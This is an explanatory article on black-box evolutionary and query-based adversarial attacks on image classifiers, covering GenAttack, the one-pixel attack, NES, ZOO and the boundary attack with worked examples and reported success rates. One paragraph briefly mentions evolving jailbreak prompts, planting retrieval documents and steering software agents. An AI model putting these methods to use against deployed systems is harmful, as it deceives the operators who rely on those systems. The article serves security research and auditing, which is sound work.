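# Black-box evolutionary search for adversarial inputs, and why it works without an explanation

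## What a query-only attacker sees and wants

Black-box evolutionary search for adversarial inputs finds inputs that a machine-learning model gets wrong. "Black-box" means that the searcher can submit inputs and read outputs but cannot see how the model works inside. The searcher makes random changes to an ordinary input, submits the variants to the model, keeps the ones whose outputs are closer to an error, and repeats the process from those. Security researchers have used it against image classifiers, speech recognisers and malware detectors, and an auditor can use it to test a system before anyone relies on it. Most of the research, and most of its vocabulary, comes from work on images.

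### From pixels to a label

An image reaches a classifier as a list of numbers. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) represents a greyscale image with one number per pixel, from 0 for black to 1 for white, and a colour image with three, for red, green and blue. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels is therefore a list of 150,528 numbers. The classifier is a function F that turns this list into a much shorter one, with a score for each class in a fixed set ("tabby cat", "bus", "ostrich"). Its last step, the softmax, converts the scores to values between 0 and 1 that add up to 1, so people read them as probabilities or confidences. The label is the class with the highest score. The decision boundary between two classes is the set of images at which they tie for the highest score.

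F's weights, often many millions of them, determine what it does to the pixels. Training repeatedly adjusts these numbers until the outputs match the known labels of a large collection of images, without anyone writing down a rule for what makes a cat.

An adversarial input, which most papers call an "adversarial example", is one that somebody has chosen or altered so that the model gets it wrong although a person would not. The change that turns an ordinary input into an adversarial one is called the perturbation. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, gave the standard demonstration on AlexNet, then a leading image network. They took photographs that the network classified correctly and computed a perturbation for each that made the network label it "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 images was about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, and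 a person can hardly tell the two versions apart.

### How big is a change?

It is awkward to check thousands of times that a person would not make the same mistake, so researchers limit the size of the perturbation instead. Three measures of size are in common use. A four-pixel image, with every pixel at a grey level of 0.5, shows how they differ. Perturbation A brightens one pixel by 0.4, and perturbation B brightens all four by 0.2.

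| | New pixel values | Pixels changed (L0) | Euclidean length (L2) | Largest change to any pixel (L∞) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

A and B have the same Euclidean length, which is the square root of the summed squares of the changes. A is smaller when measured by the number of pixels changed, and B is smaller when measured by the largest single change. The perturbation limit, usually written epsilon, is the largest size an experiment allows under a stated norm. An L∞ limit of 0.25 allows B but not A, while an L0 limit of one pixel allows A but not B, so a limit can't be interpreted without its norm.

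The norms diverge further on real images. Shifting every pixel of a 224-by-224 greyscale picture by 0.01 is very hard to see, but the change has a Euclidean length of 2.24, more than twice that of turning a single pixel from black to white. Carlini and Wagner made Inception v3, a Google image network, misclassify pictures by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, the smallest step an ordinary image file can record. They also concede that no norm matches human perception perfectly. The limit is a convenience and doesn't reliably separate visible perturbations from invisible ones.

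Szegedy and colleagues minimized the norm, looking for the shortest perturbation that would produce a given wrong label. An attacker can instead fix a limit on the norm and look for the worst error within it. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, call it a misconception that adversarial inputs should be minimally perturbed. They argue that the shortest perturbation is a fair measure of a model's sensitivity, but that a real attacker would use all of the allowed perturbation to make the model confidently wrong. They would rather plot how quickly accuracy falls as the limit grows.

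### Any error, or one in particular

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any incorrect label, while a targeted attack has to produce a class the attacker chose beforehand. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) shows a stop sign that a network classifies as a yield sign, and for a car, whether the wrong label is "yield" or something arbitrary could matter a good deal. In face recognition, a person who wants to go unrecognised needs only an untargeted attack, while a person who wants to pass for a particular someone else needs a targeted one.

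Targeted attacks are harder than untargeted ones. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, an untargeted attacker can succeed with any of 999 wrong answers, while a targeted attacker needs a specific one. The difficulty depends on the target, so Carlini and Wagner report results for the easiest wrong class, the hardest, and one picked at random. In *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks*, Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan (2016) pursue an intermediate goal, which is to push the correct class out of the model's top k guesses, since many systems get credit for a right answer anywhere in the top five.

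When scores are visible, an attacker with an untargeted goal tries to raise the highest score among the wrong classes minus the score of the correct class. This margin is negative while the classifier is right, and the attack succeeds once it turns positive.

### What the attacker gets to see

*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) sorts attacks by whether they use the target model's gradient, its scores, only its final decision, or a different model.

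Computing the gradient requires white-box access, meaning full access to the model's weights. The gradient gives the rate at which a score rises or falls as each pixel value increases. One calculation covers all 150,528 values, and the attacker can then shift each one in the damaging direction. Many published attacks work this way and are a sensible worst case for testing, but an outsider rarely has somebody else's weights.

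A query-only attacker has the same access to an online service as an ordinary customer. The service may return scores or only a label. Suppose a photograph scores 0.81 for "cat" and the attacker brightens a patch of fur. With score feedback, a fall to 0.79 shows that the change helped. With label-only feedback, the answer is "cat" both before and after, so the attacker cannot tell whether the change helped. Papernot and colleagues regard label-only feedback as the more realistic assumption for this sort of attacker, and Brendel and colleagues agree that deployed systems seldom give out scores.

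The attacker gets information by submitting queries, each of which takes time, often costs money and may alert the operator. The query budget is the number of inputs the attacker may submit, and much of the research on query-only attacks aims to reduce it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, reports that recent methods typically succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries. That figure is a rough guide at best, because the number needed varies widely with the goal, the perturbation limit and the kind of feedback.

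An attacker with no queries can still use transfer, the success of an adversarial input on a model other than the one it was found on. The attacker trains a substitute model for the same task, attacks it with white-box access, and submits only the resulting input to the target. Szegedy and colleagues measured this effect on handwritten digits. Perturbations computed for one small network caused 20.3% errors on a second network of a different size, while stronger random noise caused none.

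A substitute needs training data, and Papernot and colleagues got it from the target. They asked the target to label a handful of images, trained a substitute on the answers, used the substitute's gradients to generate new images in directions where its output was changing, and asked the target to label those too. They used the queries to train the substitute, then crafted the adversarial inputs against it. A network hosted by MetaMind, an online machine-learning service, misclassified 84.24% of the resulting inputs, and models hosted by Amazon and Google misclassified 96.19% and 88.94%. The substitute need not be the same kind of model as the target. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) extends the method to several families of classifier and reports that neural networks and logistic regression, a much simpler statistical model, both serve as substitutes for every family in the study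 except decision trees.

A black-box attacker knows more about the target than the term may suggest. As Biggio and Roli point out, anyone attacking an image classifier knows what task it performs, roughly what sort of pictures it learned from, and that its inputs are pixels. The attacker has to know which changes could affect the target's output. For example, adding code that never runs to a malicious program does nothing against a detector that watches how programs behave.

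### Variation, scoring, selection, repetition

Evolutionary search makes progress using only the answers to queries. It keeps a population of candidates, which for an image attack are usually perturbations of one photograph, and ranks them by a fitness function, a number such as the margin described above. *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the general scheme. In each round, the better candidates become parents, and the algorithm produces offspring by altering parents at random (mutation) and mixing parts of different parents (recombination). It then ranks parents and offspring by fitness, keeps the best as the next population, and repeats until a candidate succeeds or the budget runs out. No step requires a gradient or an explanation of why one candidate beat another.

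### From spam filters to agents

People were fooling classifiers well before deep learning. In 2004 Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues showed that a few well-chosen word changes would get a spam message past a simple filter and leave it readable, and Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek showed the same soon afterwards. Biggio and Roli, who worked on such problems themselves, object to histories that begin with neural networks, and they count Lowd and Meek's work among the pioneering black-box attacks.

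In 2013, two groups independently made the discovery that made the subject famous. Biggio's group wanted to evade malware detectors. Szegedy's wanted to find out what image networks had learned, so they looked for the smallest change to an image that would alter its label. The change was almost invisible, though they had expected to see it affect the object or its background. On handwritten digits, perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced the accuracy of the network they were made for to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1, which made the digits hardly readable, left 51% of them correctly classified. The direction of a perturbation therefore mattered far more than its size, and both groups used gradients to find the direction. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) then made the gradient method fast in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*.

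Attacks that did not use gradients came a little later. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune had evolved images that networks labelled with great confidence but people could not recognise, though they did not start from a photograph that anyone wanted misread. Papernot and colleagues attacked remote services in February 2016 by using a substitute model. That December Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan dropped the substitute and searched the target directly. Their first, crude method changed a randomly chosen pixel drastically and checked whether the label changed. A few tries were often enough on small images, and about 50 random pixels were enough on large ones. A second version used the scores to choose pixels and altered about 0.5% of the pixels in an ImageNet photograph. A year later Brendel and colleagues published the first label-only attack that worked on natural photographs, and the one-pixel attack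 and GenAttack used explicitly evolutionary search.

The 2026 survey by Dong and colleagues reports that evolutionary attacks on image classifiers have since moved from score feedback towards label-only feedback. Attackers also evolve prompts meant to get a language model past its safety training, documents planted where a chatbot will retrieve them, and sequences of events that lead a software agent into a harmful action. Dong and colleagues are less sure how much evolution contributes to the results. Published attacks tend to differ in several respects at once, so a better result seldom shows that evolution caused the improvement. The attacks may encode candidates differently, define fitness differently, get different feedback, and use different numbers of queries. Dong and colleagues ask for controlled comparisons with other black-box methods. Until somebody runs them, it is much safer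 to claim that evolutionary search works than that it works best.

This search works, but the reason isn't obvious. Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial inputs as pockets that random sampling around an image would seldom hit, yet a search that proposes random changes hits them routinely. How does it find them? Why can the person running it succeed without an explanation of what the model is doing, and usually still have none at the end? What does an auditor learn about a perception system when such a search succeeds or fails?

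## How mutation and selection find a misclassified image

A hypothetical classifier takes four grey pixels as input and computes 3 times pixel 1, minus 2 times pixel 2, plus pixel 3, minus pixel 4. The result is the correct class's lead over the highest-scoring wrong class (the margin with its sign reversed), so the label is wrong once the lead drops below zero. An image with pixel values 0.5, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5 has a lead of 0.4.

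An attacker may change each pixel's value by up to 0.1. The attacker can't see the weights (3, −2, 1 and −1) but can submit an image and read the lead. So the attacker picks a pixel at random, changes its value, and keeps the change only if the lead falls. Each query below includes the changes kept so far.

| Query | Change tried | Lead | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pixel 1 up by 0.1 | 0.7 | Rejected |
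| 2 | Pixel 1 down by 0.1 | 0.1 | Kept |
| 3 | Pixel 4 down by 0.1 | 0.2 | Rejected |
| 4 | Pixel 2 up by 0.1 | −0.1 | Misclassified |

The attacker never learned the weights and never changed pixel 3. Someone who knew that the model was a simple weighted sum could have worked out three of the weights from these outputs, but the procedure only uses whether the lead went up or down. The search also didn't find the most damaging perturbation. Moving all four pixels the right way would have brought the lead down to −0.3, but −0.1 was enough to cause an error.

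*Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (Roith, Bungert and Wacker, 2025) describes a published attack called SimBA, which picks a direction at random, tries a step, tries the opposite step if the first didn't help, and keeps whatever improved the score. An evolution strategy draws candidates from a probability distribution and moves the distribution towards the better ones. SimBA is close to the simplest evolution strategy, the (1+1) version, in which the attacker draws one random variant of the current image and keeps the better of the two. Other evolutionary attacks work with a whole population.

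### GenAttack

Alzantot, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *GenAttack*, built a targeted attack for score feedback, with a limit on the largest change to any pixel. The attacker makes a handful of copies of the photograph (six, in the experiments on small images) and adds different random noise to each, within the limit. After submitting them all, the attacker computes a fitness for each one:

fitness = log(target class's score) − log(sum of all the other scores)

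Suppose the target class is "bus" and a candidate image scores 0.01 for it. Its fitness is log(0.01/0.99), or about −4.6. Doubling the score to 0.02 raises the fitness by 0.7, and so does going from 0.001 to 0.002. The logarithm helps because the target class usually starts with a score close to zero, where even a doubling is a tiny change in the score itself.

The fittest candidate passes unchanged into the next generation, and children fill the other places. For each child, the algorithm draws two parents at random, with fitter candidates more likely to be parents. In the simplest setting, the candidate that scores 0.02 for "bus" is about twice as likely to become a parent as the one that scores 0.01. Crossover then builds the child by taking each pixel value from one parent or the other, in a weighted coin toss that should favour the fitter parent. (The formula in the paper divides one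 parent's fitness by the sum of both. While the fitnesses are negative, as they are until the target's score passes one half, that would favour the worse parent, so the actual program presumably does something else.)

Mutation adds fresh noise to some of the child's pixel values, chosen at random (about 5% of them in the experiments on small images). If a value has moved too far, clipping pulls it back to the limit. The search stops when the fittest candidate gets the target label or the query budget runs out.

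On ImageNet, Alzantot and colleagues made the mutation rate adaptive. The algorithm starts by changing half of the pixel values, each by up to 40% of the limit. Whenever the best fitness has not improved for 100 generations, it cuts both numbers by a tenth, down to minimums of 10% and 15% respectively. Large changes make fast progress early, but later they mostly spoil what the search has already found.

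Evaluating each candidate takes one query, so a larger population uses more queries per generation. In a test on 20 images, larger populations needed fewer generations but more queries in total, and Alzantot and colleagues chose a population of six.

The GenAttack paper compares its attack with ZOO, a 2017 attack that estimates the gradient from the model's output scores. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, GenAttack needed a median of 996 queries and ZOO needed 2,118,222. On CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32 colour photographs in ten classes, the medians were 804 and 2,064,798. Against Inception v3 on ImageNet, GenAttack succeeded on all 100 images with a median of 11,081 queries, while ZOO succeeded on 18% with a median of 2,611,456.

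These numbers are mainly of historical interest. Alzantot and colleagues also list two other attacks from about the same time that estimate gradients with far fewer queries than ZOO, needing 13,099 and 14,737 on Inception v3. GenAttack needed 15 to 25% fewer queries than these closer competitors, compared with 237 times fewer than ZOO. Without the adaptive mutation and a trick that shrinks the search space, GenAttack needed 97,493 queries.

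### The one-pixel attack

In *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017) let the attacker change a single pixel by any amount. A candidate is five numbers (the pixel's column and row, and its new red, green and blue values), compared with 3,072 for a GenAttack candidate for a CIFAR-10 image.

Su and colleagues searched with differential evolution, which makes new candidates out of the differences between old ones. The population starts with 400 random positions and colours. To make a child, the algorithm picks three candidates at random, a, b and c, and computes

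child = a + 0.5 × (b − c)

The paper prints a plus sign between b and c, but the standard method uses the difference. If a is at column 10, row 12, b at column 20, row 8, and c at column 14, row 10, the child is at column 13, row 11. The same formula gives its colour. There is no crossover. Each child competes with one existing candidate, and the fitter one survives.

The step size adjusts automatically. While the candidates are scattered over the image, the differences between them are large and the children land far from their parents. As the candidates gather around a promising pixel, the differences shrink and the search becomes finer. The one-to-one contests also keep the population varied, because a single good candidate can't replace all the others at once.

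Su and colleagues used the target class's score as the fitness on CIFAR-10 and the true class's score, which the search tries to lower, on ImageNet. They ran each attack for at most 100 generations, or about 40,000 queries. The table gives untargeted success rates on three CIFAR-10 networks. The Kaggle images are a version of the CIFAR-10 test set that includes rotated, blurred and otherwise degraded pictures.

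| Network | One-pixel attack, Kaggle images | Random pixels, Kaggle images | One-pixel attack, original images |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-convolutional network | 68.71% | 49.70% | 22.60% |
| Network in Network | 72.85% | 41.72% | 35.20% |
| VGG-16 | 63.53% | 15.57% | 31.40% |

The right-hand column is the fairer measure because the Kaggle experiment included images that the network already misclassified, while the experiment on the original images and a later study, *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019), used only correctly classified ones. On ImageNet, changing one pixel made AlexNet misclassify 16.04% of test images, with an average confidence of only 22.91% in the wrong label. Success also depended on the target class, since one pixel could often change a cat's label to dog but hardly ever to car.

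Random search, which changes randomly chosen pixels to random colours, fooled the all-convolutional network on almost half of the Kaggle images, so vulnerable pixels are common there. They are rarer on VGG-16, where differential evolution succeeded four times as often as random search. It is unclear whether the comparison was fair, because the paper describes the random search as 100 tries per image but also gives 80,000 evaluations for both methods.

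Differential evolution also uses many queries for such a small problem. The average attack on a CIFAR-10 network took between 12,400 and 20,000 queries. A 32-by-32 image has 1,024 pixels, and setting each colour channel to its minimum or maximum gives eight possible colours, so trying every combination of pixel and colour would take only 8,192 queries. Roith and colleagues make the same comparison for larger images, where there are about 400,000 combinations and a guided search is more useful.

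Roith and colleagues reran the attack on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, and it succeeded on 15.4% of them against AlexNet, close to the original figure. With a budget of 10,000 queries, it succeeded on 11.1% against VGG-16 and 7.1% against Inception v3. They also tried a (1+1) strategy that occasionally makes very large jumps. It succeeded on only 5.9% of images against AlexNet, but half of those successes took 18 queries or fewer.

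Morshed, Islam and colleagues (2026) reviewed 32 studies in *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* and say that differential evolution is still the usual choice for this attack. They complain that too many of the studies use toy datasets. Dong and colleagues report a newer use, in which researchers evolve many different one-pixel attacks on the same image to map the regions where the classifier is vulnerable.

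### Which algorithm works best?

GenAttack and the one-pixel attack solve different problems, so comparing their query counts reveals little about the algorithms. Qiu, Custode and Iacca (2021), in *Black-box adversarial attacks using Evolution Strategies*, gave three algorithms the same problem. One was the (1+1) strategy. Another was the natural evolution strategy (NES), which uses the scores of random samples to estimate which way to move its distribution. The third, CMA-ES, also learns the shape of the distribution: if certain changes tend to occur together in good candidates, it samples more in that direction. Each had 10,000 queries per image. These are the success rates against ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet network:

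| Attack | (1+1) | NES | CMA-ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, limit 0.01 | 22.1% | 35.7% | 83.5% |
| Untargeted, limit 0.03 | 48.6% | 71.0% | 99.6% |
| Untargeted, limit 0.05 | 70.7% | 89.8% | 99.9% |
| Untargeted, limit 0.09 | 95.3% | 98.9% | 100% |
| Targeted | 6.2% | 4.2% | 77.1% |

CMA-ES did clearly better than the other two methods, and its lead was largest where the task was hardest. At a limit of 0.05, though, the median number of queries was about the same for all three (17, 19 and 21). CMA-ES tests 25 candidates in each generation, so for more than half of the images it succeeded with random noise alone, before it had selected anything.

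Qiu and colleagues suggest that CMA-ES did better because it had a real population, but say this needs checking. I agree, because they ran NES with a population of one, which gives it very little information about which direction to search. Roith and colleagues gave NES 50 samples per step and up to 100,000 queries. In their targeted attacks on ResNet-50, at a limit of 0.05, it failed on only 0.8% of images and needed a median of 5,305 queries. The experiments differ in other ways, but the 4.2% in the table probably has more to do with the settings than with NES.

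The ranking of methods also changes with the task. Roith and colleagues mainly tested consensus-based optimisation, in which a population moves towards a weighted average of its best members. In untargeted attacks on Inception v3, this method needed a median of 120 queries, compared with 1,072 for NES. In targeted attacks on the same network, it failed about twice as often as NES and used more queries on average.

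*An Evolutionary, Gradient-Free, Query-Efficient, Black-Box Algorithm for Generating Adversarial Instances* (Lapid, Haramaty and Sipper, 2022) presented QuEry Attack, an untargeted attack that starts from vertical stripes instead of random noise, because earlier work had found that image networks are especially vulnerable to stripes. Its mutations add coloured squares, which get smaller as the search goes on, and its crossover swaps a run of pixels between two parents. A candidate's fitness is the correct class's lead over the other classes plus a penalty for the length of the perturbation. To choose a parent, the algorithm picks 25 of its 70 candidates at random and takes the one with the lowest fitness, so selection depends on how the candidates rank and not on how much their fitness differs.

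With a limit of 24 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale, QuEry Attack needed a median of one query on each of three ImageNet networks, so the first striped image usually worked. With a limit of 6, the attack usually had to evolve its images, and the medians were 276, 211 and 77. Square Attack, which adds random squares to one image and has no population, needed 263, 248 and 86. These similar results suggest that stripes and squares account for much of QuEry Attack's efficiency. Lapid and colleagues had trouble finding attacks to compare with theirs because much of the published code is hard to run.

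The broadest recent test is Zarzecki and Arabas's *Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2026). It compared seven algorithms, including a genetic algorithm and four versions of differential evolution, on untargeted attacks that could change every pixel. Each algorithm used its default settings, with a population of 500 and up to 500 generations. The perturbation limit mattered far more than the choice of algorithm. On CIFAR-10, nearly every attack failed at a limit of 0.01, but the genetic algorithm succeeded 97.4% of the time at 0.2. On ImageNet, no attack succeeded at 0.01, and several algorithms succeeded every time at 0.2. The percentages imply that the test used about 77 images from CIFAR-10 and only 20 from ImageNet.

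One column of Zarzecki and Arabas's results supposedly gives the average number of queries before the first success, but it is 1.0 in nearly every row where the fitness function had no penalty for large perturbations. It probably counts generations of 500 candidates. If so, algorithms without a penalty that failed in the first generation almost never succeeded in the hundreds that followed. A mild penalty raised the genetic algorithm's success rate on CIFAR-10 at a limit of 0.2 from 57.1% to 97.4%. This made more difference than switching between most of the algorithms. They think the penalty pulled the population towards smaller perturbations that still crossed the decision boundary.

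### Where the search gets stuck

When all candidates score the same, selection is random. This is a particular problem for one-pixel attacks, because a candidate close to a good pixel may score no better than one on the other side of the image.

Careless programming can create the same problem. If the algorithm lets candidates drift far outside the perturbation limit and clips them just before submitting them, many different candidates become the same image and get the same score. Roith and colleagues tested this with a version of CMA-ES in targeted attacks on CIFAR-10. It needed 984 queries on average with late clipping and 840 when the candidates couldn't leave the permitted range.

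Noisy scores also make selection unreliable. Alzantot and colleagues attacked a defence that randomly drops half of the pixels and reconstructs the picture from the rest, so the same image gets a different score each time. They submitted every candidate 32 times and averaged the scores. With a looser limit of 0.15, GenAttack still succeeded on 70% of CIFAR-10 images, but it needed a median of 5,888 evaluations of 32 queries each, or about 188,000 queries.

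A small perturbation limit can make success impossible. If each pixel in the four-pixel example could move by only 0.05, the best possible attack would reduce the lead from 0.4 to 0.05, and the label would stay correct. This calculation requires knowing the weights, so an attacker who can only query a real network can't tell whether a failed search means that no adversarial input exists within the limit or that the search missed it.

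On ImageNet, at a limit of 0.01, Zarzecki and Arabas had no successes against ResNet-18 with up to 250,000 queries per attack. At the same limit, Qiu and colleagues used CMA-ES with at most 10,000 queries and succeeded on 83.5% of images against ResNet-50, a larger network of the same family. The networks and images were different, so this isn't a clean comparison. But Qiu and colleagues also searched a much smaller space, because they evolved a 32-by-32 pattern and enlarged it to fit the photograph. That may account for some of the difference, so the lack of successes against ResNet-18 is not good evidence that it is robust.

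A search can also get stuck at a local optimum, a candidate that no small change improves although better ones exist elsewhere. Zarzecki and Arabas argue that these attacks have many local optima. They repeatedly ran a simple search on the same image, raising random pixels until the label changed and then shrinking each change as far as possible, and it kept arriving at different perturbations. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because different perturbations may just mean that there are many ways to succeed, which makes the attacker's job easier. In the four-pixel example, lowering pixel 1 and raising pixel 2 works, and so does lowering pixels 1 and 3 and raising pixel 4, even though a weighted sum has no local optimum where a search could get stuck.

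A more practical worry is premature convergence, in which the candidates become so alike that the population stops exploring, possibly while still far from a misclassified image. Crossing two identical parents produces the same image. In differential evolution, if all the candidates are the same, b − c is zero and every child is a copy. *POBA-GA* (2019), another genetic attack, tries to prevent this by starting with several kinds of noise that differ in strength and in the number and size of the altered spots. Larger populations also help but require more queries.

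Mutation can restore variety among the candidates, but GenAttack reduces mutation when progress stops. That is sensible if the changes have become too large for fine adjustment, but it is the wrong response if the candidates have become too similar. The best fitness stops improving in both cases, so the attacker can't use it to tell which problem the search has. Measuring how much the candidates still differ would help, and it requires no queries.

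## How scores or bare labels guide the search

Most of the searches described so far use a score only to decide which of two candidates is better. The difference between two scores also measures how much better, and an attacker who collects enough of these differences can estimate the gradient. A bare label gives much less information, but it is surprisingly useful near the decision boundary.

### One pixel value at a time

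The most direct way to estimate a gradient is by finite differences. The attacker raises one pixel value by a small amount h, submits the image, lowers the same value by h, submits it again, and computes

slope = (score after raising − score after lowering) / 2h

In the four-pixel classifier from the previous section, raising pixel 1 by 0.01 changes the lead from 0.4 to 0.43, and lowering it by the same amount gives 0.37. The slope is 0.06/0.02, or 3, which is pixel 1's hidden weight. With eight queries, two per pixel, the attacker can find all four weights and then move every pixel at once in the direction that reduces the lead.

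The number of queries needed to estimate the gradient grows with the size of the image. *ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) gives the figures for Inception v3, which takes colour images of 299 by 299 pixels. Each image has 268,203 values, so one full estimate of the gradient takes 536,406 queries, two for each value, and an attack can need hundreds of steps. An attacker with white-box access gets the gradient from a single backward pass through the network.

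ZOO estimates only part of the gradient at a time. It picks 128 values at random, measures their slopes with 256 queries, adjusts those values and picks another 128. On small images, this worked about as well as Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack. Targeted attacks succeeded 98.9% of the time on MNIST and 96.8% on CIFAR-10, with perturbations almost as small as the white-box attack's.

Inception v3 was harder to attack. Untargeted attacks succeeded on 88.9% of 150 images, with perturbations about three times as long as the white-box ones. Each attack measured up to 192,000 slopes, which takes 384,000 queries. Chen and colleagues also chose a deliberately difficult case, trying to make the network label a photograph of a bagel "grand piano". The attack first succeeded at iteration 15,227, after about 3.9 million queries.

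### Random directions, weighted by their scores

In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) used NES, the natural evolution strategy from the previous section, to change all the pixels at once.

Let F(x) be the score that the attacker wants to raise. NES works with the average of F over a cloud of noisy copies of x. Each copy is θ = x + σδ, where δ is a list of random numbers from a bell curve with standard deviation 1, and σ sets the strength of the noise. If π(θ) is the probability density of a copy, the average score is ∫ F(θ) π(θ) dθ. Moving x moves the cloud, so π is the only part that depends on x, and the gradient of the average is

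∫ F(θ) ∇π(θ) dθ = ∫ F(θ) π(θ) ∇log π(θ) dθ

The two sides are equal because ∇log π is ∇π divided by π. The right-hand side is again an average over the cloud, so the attacker can estimate it by sampling. For bell-curve noise, ∇log π is simply δ/σ, which gives

gradient ≈ (1/σn) × [F(x + σδ₁) δ₁ + … + F(x + σδₙ) δₙ]

The attacker multiplies each random direction by the score F measured after a step in that direction, then averages the results. This doesn't require differentiating F, so F can be any number the attacker can get by querying.

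In this form the estimate is very noisy. Ilyas and colleagues set σ to 0.001, so nearly all of each score is just F(x), the same for every copy, and the formula multiplies it by 1,000. The random directions would cancel this constant part only in a very large sample. Paired sampling removes it. For every δ the attacker also submits the copy with −δ, and uses

[F(x + σδ) − F(x − σδ)] / 2σ × δ

The subtraction cancels the constant part and the effect of any simple curvature. This leaves a finite difference along a random direction instead of along a single pixel.

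On the four-pixel classifier, with directions made of plus and minus ones to keep the arithmetic easy, two pairs might give this:

| Direction | Slope of the lead along it | Slope × direction |
|---|---|---|
| +1, −1, +1, +1 | 5 | 5, −5, 5, 5 |
| +1, −1, −1, −1 | 5 | 5, −5, −5, −5 |
| Average | | 5, −5, 0, 0 |

After four queries the attacker knows which way to move pixels 1 and 2 but knows nothing about the other two. That is enough to cause an error, as it was in the previous section. The attacker was lucky to try these directions, because others can mislead it. For example, the direction +1, +1, −1, +1 has a slope of −1, so it contributes −1, −1, +1, −1, which has the wrong sign for pixel 1, the most influential of the four.

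For a fixed number of queries, the gradient estimate gets less accurate as the number of pixels grows. Each pair of queries produces one number, which multiplies a long vector of random values, and only a small component of that vector lies along the true gradient. With m pairs and N pixel values, the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is roughly √(m/N) as long as m is much smaller than N. (A cosine of 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.) Ilyas and colleagues used 50 queries per estimate, or 25 pairs, so on Inception v3 the cosine is about 0.01, which means the estimate is almost perpendicular to the gradient.

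With the 536,406 queries that finite differences need to measure the gradient almost exactly, the random pairs in NES would produce an estimate whose cosine with the true gradient is only about 0.7. NES still saves queries because the attacker acts on a very poor estimate, moves the image a little, and estimates again. The errors in successive estimates are independent and tend to cancel, while the small correct part adds up.

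### Less and less feedback

Ilyas and colleagues defined three settings that they thought were closer to real services than unlimited access to every score. In the query-limited setting, the model returns all its scores, but the attacker can submit only a limited number of queries. The attacker estimates the gradient with NES, moves each pixel value by a fixed amount in the direction given by the sign of its estimated gradient, clips the result to the perturbation limit, and repeats.

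In the partial-information setting, the service returns scores only for its top few classes. A targeted attack that tries to get a photograph of skiers classified as "dog" can't start from that photograph, because "dog" won't be among the top classes and so won't have a score. The attack starts from a photograph of a dog instead. It alternates between moving the image as far towards the skiers as it can while "dog" stays on the list and using NES to raise the score for "dog" again. If it can't find a step that keeps "dog" on the list, it slightly loosens the limit on how far the image may differ from the skiers photograph, then tightens it in smaller steps.

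In the label-only setting, the classifier returns no score, so the attacker has to construct one. Ilyas and colleagues made 50 copies of the current image, added slight random noise to each, and measured how often the classifier still returned the target label. If it labels 30 of the 50 copies "dog", the image's score for "dog" is 0.6. An image deep inside the "dog" region scores higher than one near its edge, so the score varies smoothly enough for NES. But each score takes 50 queries, and NES needs 50 scores for one estimate, so each step takes 2,500 queries.

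They tested all three settings on Inception v3 with random target classes and an L∞ limit of 0.05, using 1,000 images for the first two and 100 for the third. With all scores, the attack succeeded on 99.2% of images with a median of 11,550 queries. With only the top label and its score, it succeeded on 93.6% with a median of 49,624 queries. With only the top label, it succeeded on 90% with a median of 2.7 million queries.

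### Skiers labelled "dog"

Ilyas and colleagues also tried the partial-information attack on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial image-labelling service. Google published no list of the labels, and the service returned a varying number of them for each image, with confidence scores that did not add up to one. The service gave a photograph of a group of skiers labels such as "skiing", but not "dog". Starting from a photograph of a dog, the team produced an image that looks like the group of skiers but that the service labelled "dog" with a score of 91%.

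They used a limit of 0.1, twice the limit in their main experiments, and reported a single example without a query count. *Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient* (2019) later estimated that the attack took about 170 gradient steps and 20,000 queries. The test proves that the attack can work on a commercial system, but one image isn't enough to estimate how often it does.

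Later researchers reported success rates against the same service, though for easier, untargeted goals. *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) tested SimBA on 50 random images, trying to remove the top three labels from each, and succeeded on 70% within 5,000 queries. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) changed the top label on 91% of 100 images with an average of 2.9 queries. It needed so few because the attackers worked out most of the direction in which to change each image from 20 networks of their own, to which they had white-box access.

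### The boundary attack

An attacker who sees only labels can't tell which small changes to the original photograph help. Brendel and colleagues instead started with an image that the model already labels differently from the original. For an untargeted attack this can be random noise, and for a targeted one it is a photograph of the target class. The attacker then tries to make this image look like the original while keeping the wrong label.

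Fitness is now the distance to the original, which the attacker can compute without a query. The model only has to confirm that a candidate is still on the wrong side of the decision boundary. Each round has two moves:

1. The attacker takes a random sideways step that keeps the distance to the original the same, and checks the label.
2. If the label is still wrong, the attacker takes a small step towards the original and checks again.

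The attacker discards any candidate that fails a check, much as a (1+1) evolution strategy does, and adapts the sizes of both steps. Close up, the boundary looks almost flat, so about half of all sideways steps should still be misclassified. If far fewer are, the steps are too long and the attacker shortens them. The search ends when the steps towards the original are almost zero.

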